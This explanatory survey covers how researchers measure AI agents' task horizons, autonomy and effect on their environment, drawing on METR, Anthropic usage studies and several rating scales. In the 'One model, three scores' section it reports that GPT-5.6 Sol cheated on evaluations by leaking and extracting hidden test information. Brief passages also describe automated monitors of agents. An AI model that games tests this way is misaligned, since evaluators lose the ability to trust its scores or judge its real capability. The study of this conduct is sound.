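By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR keeps a running record of the results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In early September 2026, Mythos Preview was still the newest entry.

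The suite has few tasks left that are hard for the strongest models. None takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest, relying on estimates for the others. When a model's horizon is this long, a few tasks can change the result a great deal. Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had already published, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of published machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Errors in the human times also affect the result, and METR's rough correction for them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25 to 40 percent.

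Sparse data affected earlier results as well. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours. It also notes that METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

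METR is more confident in the trend than in any single model's score, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model in the same direction. In its January figures, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. The faster rate depends more on the longest tasks, whose human completion times are the least reliable.

### One model, three scores

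In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

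| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

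Counting cheating as failure shows what a model completes within the rules, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy a scoring program, which is not what the evaluation was meant to measure.

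Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. But that ranking partly reflects how often each model cheats. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the same model might rank differently with another prompt.

Cheating can take skill and planning, so it may show that a system can pursue a complex goal, though that goal is a high score and not the one the evaluator set. An evaluator should therefore report how often the system cheated, along with the horizon under both the strictest and the most generous rule.

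### What human time leaves out

The time horizon doesn't measure how long a system runs. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and how long they work in real use depends partly on how people supervise them. The time horizon also doesn't measure endurance. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

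How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in one of METR's own software projects as the project's maintainers took to fix the same problems. METR's times mostly come from people new to the work, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the sample of people as very small and biased.

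Counting only successful attempts also distorts the recorded task lengths. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human testers, the testers' 50 percent horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged testers to give up early and move on. But if some testers failed because a task was hard, its recorded length is too short.

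The results apply mainly to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. In a later discussion of the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons in maths were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some areas, task length may not predict success at all. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of paid freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and how often a model succeeded at them. A long software horizon is therefore weak evidence that a system can book a complicated holiday.

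Even within software, a task's length may not match its difficulty for a model. Two of the problems in METR's project each took a maintainer five minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on one in all five attempts, but failed all eleven attempts at the other, which required simple comments in ten files. The recorded lengths can also be wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

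Most importantly for goal complexity, METR's tasks are tidy. The instructions are clear, a program can check the answer, no other people or agents are involved, and a single mistake is rarely fatal. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. The average score was 3.2 and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. With each extra point, success fell about 8 percentage points further below what task length alone would predict. Models improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks, so the trend may hold for messy work even if the measured horizons overstate the length of messy tasks that models can complete.

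A system could therefore have a horizon of many hours and still handle "sort out my mother's move" badly, because it would first have to work out what she wants. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel at least mention vague goals in their scale, so their levels remain useful alongside a time horizon.

### Is half the time good enough?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models, objects that a 50 percent success rate is too low a standard for most practical purposes. Few travellers, for example, would use the Lisbon assistant if half their bookings were wrong.

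METR chose 50 percent mainly because it is easier to measure. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths and an almost flawless test. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score 98 percent, and the 99 percent horizon of every model would be zero. METR also found that the 50 and 80 percent horizons had grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days in the original paper, so either one shows the trend.

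These positions are compatible. METR itself warns that a horizon of a certain length doesn't mean people can delegate shorter tasks, because some jobs need a success rate of 98 percent or more. The 50 percent horizon is a good way to compare models. But a company deploying a system needs to decide which tasks to give it, and Marcus is right that the horizon is a bad guide for that.

Also reporting the 80 percent horizon helps, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The same two numbers, h and β, determine both horizons, so the 80 percent figure is not independent evidence. For deployment, the actual success rate on tasks like those the system will do is more informative than any point on the curve.

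A system with a 50 percent success rate overall can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knows which tasks the system completes reliably could delegate only those.

### Building a small version

An evaluator without METR's task suite can apply the method to the work a system will do. For a travel assistant, the tasks might range from checking a museum's opening hours to rebooking a group of twelve after an airline strike. They should come from real requests, including messy ones, and run from tasks so short that the system nearly always succeeds to tasks so long that it nearly always fails.

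At least two people should do each task with the same instructions and tools as the system. METR found that 80 percent of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, so one person's time is an unreliable estimate. These people should resemble whoever would otherwise do the work, and the evaluator should record their failures as well as their times.

Estimating how long a task takes people is cheaper than timing them, but the estimates need checking. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems that people had sorted into four bands by estimated length. They set each problem's length to the geometric mean of its band's limits, so a problem rated at one to four hours counted as two hours. When they timed contractors on four problems rated at under 15 minutes, the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and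 84 minutes.

If software can't score the results, people who know the work should do it. In METR's own project, scores from different maintainers correlated at 88 to 91 percent, compared with 50 to 60 percent for contractors.

The evaluator then chooses a scaffold, adjusts it on a separate set of practice tasks, and runs the system several times on each real task. METR uses software and human reviewers to check the records of its runs for cheating. A small team should at least read the record of every surprising success.

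The number of tasks needed depends on the slope of the curve. With Opus 4.5's slope, success falls by about 10 percentage points per doubling of task length near the 50 percent horizon. If the evaluator runs 100 different tasks of about that length, the measured success rate has a 95 percent chance of being within about 10 points of the true rate, so the horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. With 25 tasks the factor is four, so if the measured horizon is two hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from half an hour to eight hours. If the curve is as steep as it was for the models in the original paper, about 45 tasks are enough to reduce the uncertainty to a factor of two.

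These figures are best cases, because they assume that every task is close to the horizon and that no two are alike. METR's results suggest the figures are about right. With 228 tasks of all lengths, its intervals typically extend by a factor of about two in either direction. Adding long tasks narrowed the intervals most for strong models. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite, but 2.3 times the estimate on the enlarged one.

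Repeating the same few tasks cannot replace adding new ones, because a system may always pass some tasks and always fail others. An evaluator can run a short pilot to find the approximate horizon, then concentrate new tasks there. When data are scarce, using one slope for all the systems under comparison also helps. On METR's own data, a shared slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each model.

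## Measuring independence from human direction

Suppose the Lisbon assistant could plan and book a whole trip alone, but the travel company that runs it requires a person to approve each payment, and one customer also checks every hotel. The developer, the company and the customer could each give a different answer about how autonomous it is, and all three could be right.

The developer would describe *possible* autonomy, how much the system could handle without help. The company would describe *permitted* autonomy, how much the system's design and permissions let it do without a person. The customer would describe *exercised* autonomy, how much the system actually does without anyone directing it, approving its actions or stepping in. Permitted autonomy can be lower than possible autonomy if the company is cautious, or higher if a careless company gives a weak system a payment card and no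 supervision.

Evaluators measure the autonomy a system is capable of by testing it, the autonomy it is permitted by examining its design and settings, and the autonomy it exercises by studying records of its use. Many published figures labeled simply "autonomy" cover only one of the three.

### Rating a design by levels

Engineers have graded machines by their independence for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scale today is the six-level one for cars from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based their scale on it, and they use "principal" to mean whoever directs the system, usually a person but sometimes another AI system.

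| Level | Driving automation (SAE) | AI agents (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything. | The system acts only as the principal dictates. |
| 1 | One automated function assists the driver. | It does a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees the rest. |
| 2 | Several functions work together, but the driver stays engaged. | It does a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take over at any time. |
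| 3 | The car drives itself in certain conditions, with a driver ready to take control. | It does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions. |
| 4 | The car needs no driver intervention in specific conditions. | It does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them. |
| 5 | The car needs no driver in any conditions. | It does all tasks without oversight. |

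Kasirzadeh and Gabriel label their levels of autonomy A.0 to A.5, with A.5 being full autonomy. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want.

The scale's weakness is that it combines the autonomy a system is capable of with the autonomy it is permitted. Most of the levels describe both what a system "can" do and how closely the principal watches it. If a company adds an approval step to an A.4 system, the system's capabilities stay the same, but the principal is now involved in every important decision. One rater might leave it at A.4, and another might move it down to A.3.

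In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade autonomy only by the user's role. They define it as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement. To show that a developer can vary autonomy alone, they imagine an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. Each time, it gets the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

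| Level | User's role | How the same agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both edit a plan and divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks which topics to explore and checks its references with the user. |
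| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off, for example on the report's format. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

An agent contacts the user at both L3 and L4, so the difference is easy to miss. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, whereas an L4 agent chooses a format and asks the user only to approve or reject it.

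The same label can mean different things on different scales. In a scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, the AI system is the "consultant" and contributes only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the *user* is the consultant, and the agent takes the initiative. A report that a system is "at the consultant level" could therefore mean that it waits for requests or that it runs the project.

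Even matching numbers can be misleading, because they can mark different positions on their scales. Feng and colleagues rate Operator, an OpenAI product that used a web browser for people, at L2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rate it, but A.2 seems the best fit, because Operator could do a range of online tasks while the user had to be ready to take over, for instance to log in. The two ratings agree about Operator, but L2 is the second of five levels and A.2 is the third of six.

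### How far autonomy is a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that the developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, because capability doesn't determine it. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, which gives it low autonomy. A much weaker agent can work unsupervised if its task is simple enough. They give the example of a program that has only a calculator but runs constantly in the background, processing large numbers of sums that nobody checks.

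Developers choose how much autonomy to permit a system. Those who assume autonomy comes automatically with better models may never ask whether their product should have less of it. Feng and colleagues point out that people learning a skill may want an agent that leaves them some of the work.

The argument doesn't apply to possible autonomy, since removing approval steps doesn't make an agent better at finishing the job. Feng and colleagues' own proposal for testing autonomy has this problem. In their "assisted evaluation", the evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent passes, it gets an L5 rating. If not, a standby user gives only the help typical of L4, such as approvals, then adds the advice typical of L3, and so on until the agent passes. The level of help at that point determines the rating.

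Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent. An agent completes 55 percent of the tasks alone, 70 percent with approvals and passwords, and 85 percent when the user also answers questions about preferences, so it rates L3. The developer then installs a stronger model and changes nothing else. The agent now completes 82 percent alone and rates L5. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a matter of design, but the rating rose without any design decision about autonomy, so the test measured how autonomously the agent could work.

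Measuring the least help an agent needs to pass is a good test of how autonomously it can operate, and better than an ordinary benchmark because it also shows what kind of help the agent needs. It is less suited to the use Feng and colleagues have in mind, which is a certificate from an outside body stating the *highest* level at which an agent will operate. To certify an agent at L3, an inspector needs to know that it will stop and consult the user even when it could carry on alone, and this test doesn't establish that.

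A certificate would also cover only one configuration. Feng and colleagues would require developers to renew it after the agent's tools or environment change, because a new tool for editing a database, for example, creates new occasions for the agent to ask permission. They add that agents at different levels can pose similar risks, as when an L5 agent can earn money by itself and an L4 agent can do so once someone clicks "approve".

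### Scoring the code without running it

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, inspect an agent's orchestration code for signs of how much autonomy the agent is allowed. This code is the part of the scaffold that passes a model's outputs to tools, other agents and people. Inspecting it costs little and can't cause an accident, because the agent never runs. The researchers developed the method on AutoGen, a popular free framework for building agents.

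Inspectors score each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The first two come under "impact" and the other three under "oversight".

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Runs in a sealed-off container | Has access to the internet and the host computer |
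| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of exchanges | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Particular settings in the code determine most of the scores. For example, a developer can set AutoGen's `human_input_mode` to "always", "terminate" or "never".

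Three researchers tried the method on ten applications. Eight could run any code, and seven never consulted the user. The researchers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.64 overall. Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67) and human in the loop (0.65), lower for environment (0.60) and observability (0.47), and lowest for actions (0.30). Actions were hard to score because developers can add their own tools that AutoGen's settings don't show.

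The consensus scores contain at least one oddity. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as having the same arrangement, in which one sub-agent needs a human and the others work without one. Their rules place such a mixture in the middle of the scale, but they scored Dream Team at the higher end for human involvement and GraphRAG at the lower end. A trial with ten applications is too small to show how common such slips would be at scale.

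A setting's name may also overstate how much human involvement it requires. Even in "always" mode, an AutoGen agent can continue after a delay without human input if the developer has given it an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues also raise a case that their scale can't resolve, in which one agent needs approval after every mouse click and another needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. They think the answer may depend on what the approvals are for.

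The attributes of actions and environment belong under the working dimension of efficacy because they concern what the system can reach. Orchestration and human involvement bear most directly on autonomy. Supervision requires observability, but an agent with excellent logs is still unsupervised if nobody reads them.

The trial's most useful finding may be that most developers kept AutoGen's default oversight settings. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that keeps code inside a container. If this pattern holds more widely, the makers of a few frameworks are setting the permitted autonomy of many products whose developers never consider it.

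### What people let Claude do

Settings can't show whether anyone uses them. The largest published study of how much autonomy agents exercise in practice is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The definition is loose, but researchers can apply it to millions of records because tool calls are easy to find.

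The study used data from two sources. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, researchers could follow a session from start to finish. In the public API, which thousands of other organisations use to build Anthropic's models into their products, the researchers could see many kinds of work but only one tool call at a time, because they could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same job.

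Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more closely defined work.

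Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around ten sessions.

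These two trends are compatible, because someone who approves each step has little reason to interrupt. Anthropic attributes them to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking every action in advance. The recorded reasons for interrupting partly support this. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had already received enough help.

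Experience may not be the only cause either. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to trust the assistant from the start.

Claude also limited its own independence by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35 percent of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. A system that asks good questions acts less autonomously than one that guesses, so a lower autonomy measurement sometimes indicates a better product.

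For the API, the researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be operating independently. They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores.

| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
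| Routine checks on whether a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

About 80 percent of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. Almost half of all calls were for software engineering.

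### Why running time is a poor proxy

The rise from 25 to 45 minutes was the study's headline result, but Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model can make the same decisions in less time, with no more supervision. Anthropic sells a version of one model that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of producing output, the faster version would finish it in 18 minutes. Splitting work among several sub-agents also shortens a turn without making the system less independent.

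Harder tasks and failures both lengthen turns. For example, if an assistant gets stuck in a loop, its turn keeps getting longer until someone notices. A short turn may mean that the assistant finished quickly or that it could not continue without help.

The figure also depends on who uses the product. If many inexperienced users join and bring small tasks, long turns become a smaller share of the total, and the 99.9th percentile can fall even if existing users keep the same habits. This may have happened after mid-January.

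Counting human inputs is more direct. Anthropic did this for its own staff and found that the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude. Reporting the success rate alongside the count is important because interventions also fall when people stop watching.

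### Checking the ratings

The API results depend on Claude's judgement of what Claude was doing. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data, although they checked the ratings against internal data where they could. When Claude classified a tool call as having no human involved, it was nearly always right. But it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, such as when a person's message was only content for the system to moderate. The share of calls with a human involved is therefore probably below 73 percent.

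Anthropic may also have missed some human review, since a customer's employee might check an agent's work after it leaves the API. This would make the agent look more independent than it was. Some actions may not have been real. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls were security tests, and it could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through.

The score levels had no fixed criteria, so Anthropic treats the scores as suitable for comparisons but not as precise measurements. Even the comparisons are hard to interpret. Meeting reminders score 7.6 for autonomy, presumably because they go out automatically, but sending them takes very little judgement. A program that prepares a legal strategy for a lawyer to approve might score lower despite making far more decisions.

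To check a model's ratings of how independently an AI system worked, an evaluator could ask volunteers for complete records of their sessions and have people rate a sample without seeing the model's scores. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would measure how closely the two sets of ratings match. The evaluator could also include cases with known answers, such as a job that ran overnight with nobody present. Ratings from another developer's model would help reveal whether Claude rates its own sessions too leniently, though both models could make the same mistake.

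The sample also gives more weight to long jobs. An agent that edits a file 200 times contributes 200 tool calls, while one that makes a single large payment contributes one. The 0.8 percent figure is therefore a share of actions and doesn't measure what share of agents do something irreversible.

### What "deployment overhang" shows

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy (possible autonomy) than people let them exercise (exercised autonomy). Anthropic offers three pieces of evidence.

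The longest turns grew smoothly and didn't jump when new models came out. This suggests that habits, trust and product design affect how long people let an assistant work, but it doesn't show how much more the assistant could have handled. The figures for Anthropic's staff are even weaker evidence that the assistant had capacity for independent work that people weren't using. Success rose and interventions fell, but one would also expect this if the models were improving and people were relying on them accordingly, with no unused capacity.

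The remaining evidence is a comparison with METR's time horizon, which was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long a task would take people. The two are easy to confuse. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says a later METR result showed that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, which sounds like the model's own running time.

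An overhang may well exist, because people are slow to change their habits and default settings hold many of them back. To show it, evaluators would need to randomly assign people with similar tasks to step-by-step or automatic approval, then compare the completed work and the damage. If results were equally good with automatic approval, step-by-step approval would be unnecessary for those tasks. If they were worse, some of the apparent overhang would be justified caution. Neither result would settle whether people should grant more autonomy, since they might prefer to keep control of work that a system could do.

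### Later field data

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It makes little use of running time as a measure. Instead, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, separated planning (what to do) from execution (how to do it), and attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but 20 percent of the execution decisions.

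The study also counted actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and found that each prompt led to about 10 on average. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning. Sessions with expert users had 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. This difference may partly reflect how experts write, since a long, precise prompt can set off many actions while leaving the system little to decide.

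A model again made the classifications. The study also left out sessions that ran without a person at the keyboard, where exercised autonomy is probably highest. Anthropic describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems perform and how well people oversee them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale Anthropic used, which was developed by the research institute Epoch AI and runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, the system completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26 percent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none at AL5. It based the ratings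 on internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work AI produced carries risk.

The same disclosure describes agents that are constantly monitored but have almost no human oversight. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an automatic monitor examined every action before it went ahead, blocking about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases a week reached a person. These agents therefore score very high on a measure of independence from people. An evaluator should record automatic monitoring as a safeguard, not as a reduction in autonomy.

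Outside researchers have much less data. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, observes that Anthropic can measure autonomy in ways nobody else can because it holds the usage data. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the research arm of Jellyfish, a company that analyses software teams, is at least a partial exception. It combines Claude Code usage data with records of the programmers' output on GitHub. It also selects the most autonomous agents by the length of their turns, so it has the same problems as other measures based on running time. But it shows that outsiders can study exercised autonomy if the organisations using a product share their data.

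### One assistant under two settings

The split between planning and execution shows why measures of autonomy "must encompass many dimensions", as the US standards agency NIST put it long before language models. Wilson and colleagues, who quote this line, give the example of a robot that finds its way without help but relies on people to set its goals. Cihon and colleagues report that NIST's 2005 guidance also included the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment. Those belong elsewhere in an agentic profile, but autonomy itself still has several dimensions: who starts the work, who plans it, who approves each action and who can interrupt it.

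For example, a programming assistant might complete 70 percent of a set of test tasks without help. A programmer asks it to repair a faulty payment page, first with approval required for every action and then with full automatic approval. In this example, each session has four prompts and each prompt leads to ten actions, which are round numbers close to the averages in Anthropic's June study. The programmer interrupts 5 percent of turns when approval is required and 9 percent when it is automatic, rates borrowed from the February study's figures for new and experienced users.

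| Measure | Approval for every action | Full automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Possible autonomy: test tasks completed without help | 70% | 70% |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level | A.2 | A.3 |
| Feng and colleagues' level | Between L1 and L4 | L4 |
| Cihon and colleagues' human-in-the-loop score | Lower | Higher |
| Prompts, approvals and interruptions per session | About 44 | About 4.4 |
| Human inputs per action | 1.1 | 0.11 |

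Possible autonomy stays the same because the model, tools and tasks haven't changed. Interruptions become more frequent, but human involvement falls to a tenth because forty approvals disappear. An evaluator who reported only interruptions would conclude that the programmer had begun supervising more closely.

Under the default setting, the assistant doesn't clearly belong to one level of Feng and colleagues' scale. It plans its own steps, as it would at L3 or L4, but needs permission to carry out each one, as it would at L1. Under automatic approval, it rates L4 because it still asks when it gets stuck and the programmer can still redirect it. In Safin and Balta's version, the human at L5 "can intervene", so the assistant might rate L5. Anyone reporting a rating should therefore specify which version of the scale they used.

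Switching on automatic approval doesn't change who starts the work either. With it on or off, the assistant does nothing until the programmer writes a prompt, and it doesn't look for faults on its own. A profile that gives autonomy a single number should at least note this.

Counting all 44 inputs also assumes that approvals are real decisions. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", where users approve actions without much thought. If the programmer clicks "yes" forty times without reading, the measured permitted autonomy is low, but the assistant is in effect working alone. The evaluator can look for this by recording how often the programmer rejects or changes a proposed action and how long each approval takes. A more direct test is to insert a few plainly wrong actions, in a copy of the project where they can do no harm, and count how many the programmer approves.

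## Measuring effects on the environment and adaptation to the unexpected

Two travel assistants under the same supervision have the same autonomy. If one can only reserve a hotel room and the other can empty a bank account, they differ in efficacy, which is how much a system can change and how much those changes matter. They may also differ in adaptability. When a hotel redesigns its booking site, for example, one assistant may find the new button while the other fails to.

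### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's efficacy with a matrix of its degree of impact and its type of environment. A system with constrained impact can take few actions, or only actions with small, local and temporary effects. Intermediate impact means lasting changes to several parts of the environment, and comprehensive impact means nearly full control of it. A simulated environment is contained and often resettable. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people. In a physical environment, it acts directly on tangible objects.

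| Environment | Observation only | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

AlphaGo plays superbly, but it rates E.1 because it can affect only the outcome of a game. ChatGPT-3.5 rates E.2 because its answers affect the world only if someone acts on them. A Waymo car rates E.4 because it moves among other road users and a collision can't be undone.

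Outside the "observation only" column, one step down the matrix adds as much as one step to the right, so full control of a simulation counts the same as a slight effect on the physical world. A thermostat warms a real room without anyone's help, so it seems to belong at E.3, above ChatGPT-3.5 and level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a web browser. Few people would agree with that ranking. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the levels as rough guides and accept that the weights may need adjusting.

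The bank's trading program doesn't clearly fit any cell. It trades real money, so its environment isn't simulated. No person stands between the program and the market, so the environment isn't mediated, and the program touches no objects, so it isn't physical either. If the program's impact is intermediate, one rater could choose E.3 and another E.4. The gap is awkward because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves illustrate high efficacy with a financial adviser that executes trades worth millions of dollars.

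The mediated row also mixes efficacy with autonomy. If the bank required an employee to approve every trade, the program would fit that row and could drop from E.4 to E.3, even though each trade would move as much money as before. "Observation only" is doubtful in this row too. A program that monitors new laws and posts briefings changes no records, but officials may act on what they read. ChatGPT-3.5 affects the world in the same way, through the actions of people who read its output.

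Kasirzadeh and Gabriel first distinguish environments by whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them, and how they affect others. These criteria are better than the three categories that follow from them. By these criteria, a market is much closer to a road than to a board game. Zhu and Cai's scale of environments can also accommodate such cases, because its middle range covers live services with bounded effects.

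### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Wilson and colleagues applied to their maze, replaces these judgements with a calculation. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005), treating a system's actions as messages that it sends into the world and later receives through its sensors. Its empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information that can get through:

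empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S) = max over p(a) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here A is the action, S is what the system senses afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. H(S) is the uncertainty about what the system will sense, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, I(A; S), is how much the action reveals about S. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S) over all choices of p(a), so it depends on what the system could do rather than what it usually does.

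If every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in a later introduction, also called *Empowerment*. If the Lisbon assistant can book hotel A, book hotel B, cancel or wait, and each action leads to a different booking status, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If both booking buttons book the same hotel, only three results remain and empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. Unreliable actions also reduce empowerment. For example, if each of two buttons produces the other's result one time in ten, they give 0.53 bits instead of 1.

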